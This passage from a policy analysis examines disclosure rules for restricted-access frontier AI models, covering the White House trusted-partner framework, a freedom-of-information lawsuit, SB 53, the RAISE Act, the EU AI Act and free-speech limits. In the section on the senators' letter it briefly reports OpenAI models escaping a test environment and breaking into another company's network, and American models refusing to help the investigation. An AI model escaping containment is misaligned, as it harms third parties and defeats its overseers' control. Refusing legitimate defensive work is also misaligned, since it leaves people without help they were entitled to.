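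Critics disagreed about what should replace the arrangement. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objected mainly to the government's power over releases and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", which section 3 had disclaimed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected mainly to which part of the government held that power, and was a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to put a civilian agency in charge. Publishing the framework would help both of them argue their case, but it would not satisfy either.

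### Becoming a trusted partner

By September, companies wanted trusted-partner status but did not know how to get it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that the status might be among the most sought after in corporate America. The regional hospital group would have been worse off under the government's process than under the AI companies' own programmes, since OpenAI at least publishes its broad factors for Daybreak and a way to apply.

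The June ban on foreign nationals also created a problem for organisations outside the United States. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, had reportedly received an earlier Anthropic model, apparently Mythos Preview. If its staff had moved on to Mythos 5, the ban would have cut them off. No public record shows whether ENISA lost any access, or whether it was one of the trusted partners when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June.

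Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the framework, and that US allies would be "left guessing". An agency such as ENISA could hardly plan its defences around a model that another government might withdraw within hours under rules ENISA could not read. Publishing the names of those with access would not be enough, because ENISA would need to know in advance whether foreign bodies were eligible and what would happen to their access in an emergency.

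### What the senators and the coalition asked for

The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked about nine matters:

1. the public process and standards for deciding that a model is risky enough to restrict
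2. the legal authority for restrictions, including those on foreign nationals inside the United States
3. which agencies and officials make the decisions
4. whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
5. how an affected company can submit evidence, respond and appeal
6. the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions, and for telling an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
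7. the legal authority for changes to a model that officials request, even informally, and how they keep a record of them
8. how the government will avoid disrupting access for US customers, allies, critical infrastructure and foreign employees who pose no risk
9. whether the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI could push customers towards Chinese or other foreign models

The senators did not ask who the trusted partners were in any of their nine questions. They mainly wanted to know when the government would restrict a model, and the appeal in their fifth question seems to be for developers. The answers would not necessarily help a customer that officials had left off a list. The seventh question, however, covers the sort of informal pressure that a rule about published orders would miss.

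The senators argued that unpredictable, secretive restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. They also cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. Both examples are about losing access more than about secrecy. Publishing the rules would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner or made an American model less likely to refuse. It might still have helped customers judge how often such interruptions would happen, though that is a weaker benefit.

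On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president to ask for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the group with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged politically from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to read it before writing its own rules.

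The coalition accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, for confidentiality or national security, but insisted that it publish the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". This compromise is hard to apply because operational details could include the deadline for a decision, which seems harmless to publish, or the way the government stores an unreleased model, which could help a thief.

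The senators' and the coalition's letters both asked for some form of disclosure of the criteria, but neither asked for the partners' names. The day after the coalition's letter, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

### The freedom-of-information lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the recipients as well as the rules. On 7 August it sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked for the text, participants and legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

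The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. No agency had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued. In its complaint, the group compared this delay with the aftermath of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. The comparison is fair on speed, but an account of a past incident is less likely than the requested records to reveal how current defences work.

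In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused all of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal as coming despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

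| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a secrecy provision in another law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a secrecy provision in another law; confidential business information |

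The index is the best public evidence so far of how the government chose partners. Nearly all of the 28 messages were emails to AI companies, and they identified the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says it is keeping the messages secret because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So companies apparently proposed customers and officials cleared them, at least in these cases. This fits CNBC's report that partner lists needed approval, but the index does not show how often officials said no.

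If this was the usual route, a hospital would first have had to get onto an AI company's list. Publishing the government's criteria would then have only partly explained why a hospital lacked access, because the company might have left it off the list before any official saw its name.

Officials sent the first message on 25 June, the day before Mythos 5 partly returned and OpenAI announced its limited release. They were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before they had a final framework. They sent an average of more than two messages a week until mid-September, which suggests a routine procedure more than a one-off emergency response.

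The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with what the White House said in August. It protects information the government has classified, and the government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But three days after the date on the document, the official declined to "broadcast" the framework in a remark that implied it was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. A judge could examine the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by early November.

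The business ground is weaker in that it protects the companies' customer lists, which they could disclose themselves, as Anthropic did with some of its first Glasswing partners. If they did, the government would still have its other two grounds, but it could rely less heavily on commercial confidentiality.

The only document the government identified on legal authority was the draft executive order, written more than a week before Trump signed the final one. The signed order cites the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but names no particular law. The index also lists nothing described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation. The terms may exist in some other form, or there may be no written terms.

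The government maintained that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That position rules out the coalition's compromise, under which the government would release the standards and withhold the sensitive portions.

### What the case can and cannot show

Nobody can tell from these events whether the government showed favouritism, but there is reason to ask. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and the government later shut down Anthropic's models. But OpenAI, which had a less contentious relationship with the administration, also had to limit its new model. As with Glasswing, checking for favouritism would require the names of those left out, and the government has not released even the names of those it cleared.

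The events are equally poor evidence that secrecy made anyone safer. Withholding the partners' names may have kept thieves from targeting them, but there is no similar group of publicly named partners from the same months to compare them with. The effects of secrecy are also hard to separate from those of the restrictions themselves, as the senators' examples showed.

Existing ways of getting information were not enough in this case. Between late June and the end of October, a Senate letter, a broad coalition and a freedom-of-information lawsuit did not get the government to publish any criterion or partner's name. Freedom-of-information law also applies only to government records, so it would not have helped in April, when Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview.

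Another country might do better, particularly if its legislature had already decided what officials must publish. US officials were also improvising, since they started clearing partners before finishing the rules for it. With more time, they may become more open or get used to working in private.

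## What current AI laws require companies to disclose about access

Suppose a provider offers a new frontier model only to 50 organisations it has chosen, including a bank in Frankfurt, and turns down a regional hospital group that applied. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require the provider to publish or file documents about the model, but none requires it to publish the names of the 50 organisations or tell the hospital group how it chose them.

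The table applies the same questions to each law, to the main federal bill, and to a proposal Anthropic made in 2025.

| | Does it apply to the 50-member release? | Criteria | Recipients | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | General restrictions on use, to the public |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | No | No | General restrictions on use, to the public |
| EU AI Act | Yes, because of the Frankfurt bank | Only for outside evaluators, under a voluntary code | No, unless the Commission asks | Usage policy and licence, to regulators on request and to companies building on the model |
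| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | No | No | Restrictions, to the public |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Probably | No | No | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

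The main disclosure duty in California's SB 53 begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving access to a single customer is enough, so the act clearly applies to a release to 50 customers.

The act makes an exception for access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. An independent evaluator such as METR can therefore test a model before the developer has published anything. A bank that searches its own software for flaws is using the model rather than evaluating it, but a provider might call the bank a tester and argue that it gave access mainly to get the bank's feedback. That label would not decide the question in court, but the act gives no further guidance on mixed purposes.

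The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

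Only the item on restrictions deals with the terms of access. It would cover a rule that all 50 recipients may test only systems they own. It would not cover a clause that one bank negotiated for itself, which is not generally applicable, or a price, which does not restrict use. It is less clear whether the item covers the criteria for choosing recipients. A cautious provider might well disclose that only vetted organisations may use the model. The standards for vetting are harder to fit under the item, because they determine who becomes a user and the item covers only restrictions on uses.

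Large developers must also publish their safety framework, including their approach to reducing catastrophic risks. If a provider relies on vetting to reduce those risks, it should describe the vetting there, though the act does not specify how much detail is required. The provider must then follow its framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If it promised to admit only organisations with strong security and then admitted an investor with careless security, California's attorney general could sue. A provider that made no specific promises would face less legal risk, so the act gives companies some reason to keep their criteria vague.

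The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many cyberattacks. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack is supervising it. The published risk summaries could therefore omit the danger that led the provider to restrict the model.

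The provider must publish a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Giving access to another 150 organisations would not require a new report. It is less clear whether offering the same model with fewer safeguards would, which is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

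A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. Charnock and colleagues recommended including how many employees have access and how senior they are, but the law does not require this.

The state might also not hear about a recipient that lost control of its access. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's weights and someone dies or is injured. If a thief used a bank's login details to reach the model, that access would not count because it would not involve the weights.

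### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed the same effective date in late October.

The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definition of "deploy" and requires the same seven items in the transparency report, so the answers for the 50-member release are the same as under California's law. New York is stricter in other respects, requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

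New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. A privately held company must list every owner of 5% or more. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so the list will often be empty. The office will publish the names of the developers that have filed. Officials who wanted to know whether a private company had favoured its investors would have a list of the larger investors but no list of customers to compare it with.

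The office might be able to ask for disclosure about access under Section 1429, which lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. This is the closest thing in current US law to a power to require such disclosure. However, the section's examples concern safety incidents and frameworks, and a provider could argue that fairness between customers is a different subject.

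The hospital group could not enforce any of this itself. Only the attorney general can sue for violations of SB 53's transparency rules, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue.

Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would have an outside verifier read the unredacted documents every year and assess whether the redactions were lawful, and the public would get a summary.

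### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties begin when it places a general-purpose model on the market. Article 3 defines this as first making the model available on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The duties can apply even if the model is not offered to the public. Supplying it to the Frankfurt bank would be enough, but the duties would probably not arise if all 50 recipients were American and used the model only in the United States.

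The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This would make it harder for a provider to describe an operating bank as a tester than it is in California.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. The public could therefore learn from the list that a restricted model exists, but not who has access to it.

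Article 53 requires providers to prepare technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the acceptable-use policy, release date, distribution methods and licence. Companies that build the model into their own AI systems receive much of the same information, so a security vendor among the 50 could get it but the hospital group could not. The only document providers must publish under Article 53 is a summary of their training content.

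Providers can use the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories use its documentation form to record how they distribute the model and what level of access each channel gives. Its safety and security chapter lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce risk. Signatories must report their safety measures to the AI Office, so the office should learn that a provider vets its users and, in outline, how. The provider publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

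The Code does contain one rule on criteria. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must also publish the criteria they use to assess evaluators' applications. This would help a research group that wants to test the model for dangers, but not a hospital that wants to use it to repair its systems.

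Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 91 lets it request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks.

The Commission could probably use Article 91 to get the 50 names if the provider relied on vetting as a safety measure, because it would be hard to judge the vetting without knowing who had passed. But the Commission must state the purpose of its request, and suspicion of favouritism would be a weak one because the act does not require providers to treat applicants fairly. Even if the Commission got the names, Article 78 would require it to keep confidential business information secret, so the hospital group would not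 learn them.

### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules for the largest developers in July 2025, before the governors of California and New York had signed their states' laws. Its example thresholds are about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Companies would publish a safety framework and certify that they followed it. They would also publish, "at the time of deployment", a system card reporting how they had tested the model and what they had done about the risks.

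Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* does not define deployment, so a company could dispute whether a release to 50 customers counts, though it probably would. The proposal contains nothing about access criteria, recipients or terms, so it would require slightly less disclosure about access than SB 53, under which companies must disclose general restrictions on use. It would also let companies redact "confidential business information", a broader category than trade secrets that could easily include a customer list.

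Anthropic made the proposal nine months before it launched Project Glasswing, when restricted access was a smaller issue. It argued for flexible minimum standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months. That is a reasonable argument against writing the details of safety tests into law, but it applies less well to disclosing who has access, since a list of customers doesn't depend on evaluation methods.

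### Federal bills and state law

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

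Several proposals in Congress would override, or preempt, state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted only laws specifically about developing AI models, for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would preempt state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

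The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, defines "deploy" almost as the state laws do, so it too would apply to the 50-member release. It would improve on those laws in two relevant ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon", even if a human directs the attack. It also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, if that change calls for a new risk assessment. Offering new users a version with fewer safeguards might well qualify.

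The bill would require the developer to publish the model's restrictions, but not its recipients or the criteria for choosing them. Its public registry would list developers. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. That organisation might see the customer list, but only while checking how well the company managed catastrophic risk.

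The bill would also affect decisions like the government's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an emergency order would have to state its basis, the restrictions it imposed and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress would receive every order. These requirements would answer several questions in the five senators' August letter, but the bill would not require the government to name the organisations it cleared for access.

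The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. A state might still be able to require disclosure about access on other grounds, such as fair competition, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws. Providers would probably argue that access rules for dangerous models are part of managing catastrophic risk, and a court would have to decide.

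### Free speech

A legislature could require more disclosure than any of these texts do, but American courts treat some disclosure duties as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Whether a court upholds such a duty often depends on how strictly it examines the law.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. A state may compel a business to make "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms on which it offers its services, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. A duty to publish a restricted model's price, conditions of use and application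 process would fit this description well.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about state services, including abortion, because the clinics did not provide those services and the subject was controversial. The Court also rejected a second notice, for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had not shown that the problem was more than hypothetical. A legislature that wanted disclosure about access would therefore need evidence of harm. The smaller banks that could not learn what Glasswing partners had found would be better evidence than a suspicion of favouritism.

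*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) suggests that disclosure duties should be written to require facts rather than opinions. California had required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on contentious subjects. A duty to publish existing access criteria would mostly require facts. But if a law made a provider explain why it considered applicants from a particular country untrustworthy, the provider could make much the same objection as X.

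A March 2026 ruling was more favourable to disclosure. A federal district judge declined to suspend California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, while a challenge by the AI company xAI continued. The judge did not accept that the law forced xAI to express opinions, and found its trade secret claims too general. This was a preliminary decision by one trial court, and it concerned training data rather than customers, but the reasoning would help a state defend a law that required factual information about access.

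Courts have not settled whether the lenient test applies outside advertising. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to apply it to a rule that made companies report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A court might also refuse to apply it to a requirement that a provider list recipients on its website.

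A confidential register would avoid some of these problems, but it could still be challenged. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though California had promised to keep the names secret. The state had rarely used the lists to investigate fraud and had accidentally published some of the filings. The case rested on donors' freedom of association, which a bank buying software could hardly claim. Even so, a state would be wise to collect only names it has a definite plan to use, and to store them securely.

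### Trade secrets and public records

A customer list can be a trade secret under US law if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy has economic value. A provider would have a plausible claim for the 50 names, since rivals could use them to find buyers. The claim would be weaker for any recipient the provider had already named or that had announced its own access, as Mozilla did.

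Trade-secret status does not permanently protect a company's information from disclosure by the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it published secrets after promising to protect them. It owed nothing for data that a company had submitted knowing the law allowed publication. A law requiring companies to name future recipients of access would therefore be legally safer than one that made past filings public. It could still fail in court. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, even though the law applied to future sales.

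Information that a provider files with a regulator is not necessarily available through a freedom-of-information request. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt reports on safety incidents and internal use from their states' public-records laws. Neither exemption mentions customer lists, because neither act requires companies to file them.

At the federal level, the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold business records in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that the government could withhold commercial information that its owner kept private and had supplied under an assurance of privacy, without showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The government relied partly on this exemption for commercial information in October when it withheld its messages about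 trusted partners. Unless Congress specifies which parts of a federal register are public, the government would probably refuse a journalist's request for them too.

### Privacy in the European Union

In the EU, the main obstacle to disclosure is the right to privacy. An EU directive had required member states to let anyone look up who ultimately owns a company. In November 2022, the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in *WM and Sovim*. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim, but held that giving everyone access went further than strictly necessary. Journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering could still have a legitimate interest in seeing the information.

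That judgment protected the personal data of individual owners, and a list of companies raises fewer difficulties. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the court struck down a rule that published the names of everyone who received certain EU farm subsidies, but only as it applied to individuals. It upheld the rule for companies and other legal entities. An EU law could therefore probably require a provider to name the Frankfurt bank, but a requirement to name the individual security researchers whom OpenAI has approved for Daybreak Blue would be much harder to defend in court.

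## The case for requiring disclosure

People who want the law to require more disclosure about restricted access make four main arguments. Each supports a different kind of disclosure, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Whoever decides who may use a powerful capability, for the sake of public safety, exercises a kind of public power. People with public power should explain how they use it. | Publish the criteria and procedure, and give refused applicants reasons |
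| Fair competition | Early access helps a company against its rivals. Someone who selects in secret can favour customers, investors or large incumbents, and nobody will notice. | Let an independent body see recipients, refusals and terms |
| Preparedness | Organisations without access still have to defend themselves. They plan badly if they don't know who has access or how to get it. | Publish eligibility rules, totals by sector and results |
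| Concentration of power | Exclusive use of the strongest models could give a few people a lasting advantage. Nobody can check an advantage they don't know about. | Report internal use, as well as outside recipients, to a regulator |

### Accountability

In its June commentary, RUSI asked who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It accepted that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but objected that a small group increasingly decides access as a matter of national security, on terms nobody else can see. RUSI contrasted the US executive order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under published legal powers.

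The first premise is easy to accept for governments but more debatable for companies, which normally owe a rejected customer no explanation. Restricted models differ because of the reason providers give for restricting them. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview to protect the public, and then decided whose software to protect first. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, objected that Anthropic would inevitably miss things, and that people who never had a say would suffer the consequences. If a provider restricts a model for the public's sake, the public can fairly ask whether its choices serve that purpose. The argument is much weaker for tiers that depend only on price.

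Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where people outside the banks need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than it supports publishing names, since bank supervisors keep much of what they learn about individual banks confidential.

Disclosing criteria and reasons would therefore solve most of the problem, but recourse requires more than disclosure. OpenAI could publish perfect criteria for Daybreak and still refuse to hear appeals. A provider could also publish sensible criteria and ignore them, so someone independent would have to check a sample of its decisions.

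RUSI proposes starting with a few minimum norms and leaving formal standards for later. The norms would include a shared vocabulary for levels of access, and published criteria for triggering a government review and for qualifying as a trusted partner. RUSI points out that the term "trusted partner" does not specify what the recipient can do with the model, so it does not describe a level of access.

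Published standards might also protect the companies. Each company now negotiates with the government alone, and RUSI argues that a common standard would make it easier to resist pressure. This is plausible for informal requests, like the one OpenAI accepted in June. A common standard would have helped Anthropic less, because the Commerce Department used a legal power.

### Fair competition

Singh, writing for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, warned that Project Glasswing could break US antitrust law. The security company CrowdStrike was a partner but smaller competitors were not, and Google could fix its browser while makers of rival products waited. Singh noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

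Singh feared that the excluded companies would be more exposed once Anthropic released the model to everyone. So far this has happened only in part. Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, in June, but limited the riskiest cybersecurity functions, so attackers did not get everything the partners had.

The legal claim depends on facts that outsiders don't have. Singh relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements between companies. It would be hard to call the selection an illegal boycott if Anthropic chose its partners alone, but the case would be much stronger if the partners helped decide whom to leave out. Singh suggests that companies planning such a programme ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether a proposed collaboration is legal. The department issued several of these quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. To get one,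 a provider would have to disclose its plans to the department, and officials could examine how long the exclusive access would last.

Some older evidence suggests that investors get special treatment. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that some of the agreements gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment, and that investors could get technical and business information that competitors might not have. The information dates from 2024 and concerns the companies' general dealings, so it is a reason to check the restricted programmes but does not prove that anyone received favours in them.

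The study is also a useful example of how to check. Press releases had left gaps, so the FTC used its legal power to make all five companies answer questions. It then published its findings with trade secrets aggregated or anonymised. But the process took a year, from the orders in January 2024 to the report in January 2025. Anthropic extended Glasswing to other organisations after about two months, so an investigation at that speed would have ended long after the first partners lost their exclusive lead. A standing duty to keep and file records would make the information available much sooner.

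Besides the recipients, those records would need to include the dates and terms of access and the names of applicants the provider refused. Suppose two security vendors of similar size apply in the same week, and the one that spends more on the provider's other products gets access four months before the other. An investigator could not discover this from published criteria or a list of successful applicants. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "often included major enterprise customers". That alone does not prove favouritism, since large customers may also run the most important software.

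Keeping the government's review process secret creates a different competitive problem. As The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) explains, a review before release is a burden, and developers who know what it involves can prepare for it. The article suggests that including open-source developers in the briefings would resolve most of the complaint. That would inform the affected companies rather than the public, and it would not tell customers why they lack access.

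### Preparedness

In May, 35 members of Congress from both parties asked the national cyber director for "clear, consistent criteria" on expanding, limiting or delaying access to models like Mythos. In their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026), they also asked for a voluntary framework to clarify who was eligible, how vetting worked and how a recipient could lose access. They were worried about time, with more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model.

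The members did not explicitly ask the government to publish the framework. The one it finished in August may have been clear to the companies it briefed, but no one else could see it. A law based on this argument would have to require the framework to be public as well as clear.

The letter cites an April report that CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian infrastructure, did not have access to Mythos. A hospital that expected CISA to warn it about flaws found with the model would have had to learn from the news that the agency lacked access.

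ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, could not plan for losing access to Anthropic's Mythos either. It lost access in June, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), though no official record mentions this. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the preview version. If the US government had published rules for foreign users in an emergency, ENISA might still have lost the model, but it could have arranged a substitute beforehand.

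Knowing who has access is less useful than supporters of disclosure assume. A hospital mainly needs the maker of its patient-records system to find and fix the system's flaws. The hospital can ask the maker whether it has used Mythos, and needs a disclosure law only if the maker won't answer or a contract prevents it from answering.

Totals by sector would be more useful. The Schneier essay argues that Mythos probably works best on software similar to its training data, such as major browsers, and less well on medical devices or regional banking systems. An attacker who knows those systems could compensate for the model's weakness, and fifty large companies lack some of the expertise needed to defend them. If a provider reported that it had admitted 60 software companies and no makers of medical devices, hospitals and officials would know which sector had been left out.

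The essay also calls for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with Mythos' severity ratings in 89% of 198 reviews, but it had not reported how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. A hospital with two security staff would want to know that rate before applying, because checking false alarms could take up all their time.

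### Concentration of power

Davidson and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, warned that company chiefs or officials could demand exclusive access to advanced AI "on security or productivity grounds", and might use it to seize power. *The Coup That Arrived Early* applies this warning to Project Glasswing. It accepts that Anthropic's intentions appear genuine, but argues that exclusive access is a risk whatever the motive, even when a coalition shares it.

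This argument seems weak for Glasswing as it now stands. The programme has about 200 members in many countries, some of them competitors, and they could hardly plan a seizure of power together without anyone finding out. The argument is stronger for a provider's own staff, because a few of them may have sole access to a model, with fewer safeguards, before the public knows it exists.

Their advantage could also grow. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If a company uses such gains to build its next model sooner, early internal access could widen its lead with each model. How long the lead lasts depends on whether competitors make similar gains. As long as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay close, each limits what the others can do with a private model. The danger is greatest if one of them pulls far ahead,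 and outsiders would struggle to detect that if the company kept its best model to itself.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most disclosure duties begin only when a provider releases a model to outsiders. California and New York are partial exceptions because they require summaries of internal use. The paper contrasts AI companies with US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

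This argument supports regular reports to a regulator on what unreleased models can do, how many employees use them, how senior those employees are, and which officials or outsiders have special access. Publishing the reports in full could backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed it had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to do the same.

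Self-reporting has a weakness, because anyone planning to misuse a model would be very unlikely to report it. An auditor would need to see the access logs.

### Would disclosure change anything?

Disclosure may achieve little if nobody can act on it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The natural US recipient of a confidential register would be the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, now called CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Evidence in the register that the White House had favoured a company might therefore go no further than the White House. Congress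 has not provided an independent check either. In October, Democrats were still pressing for answers about the AI framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

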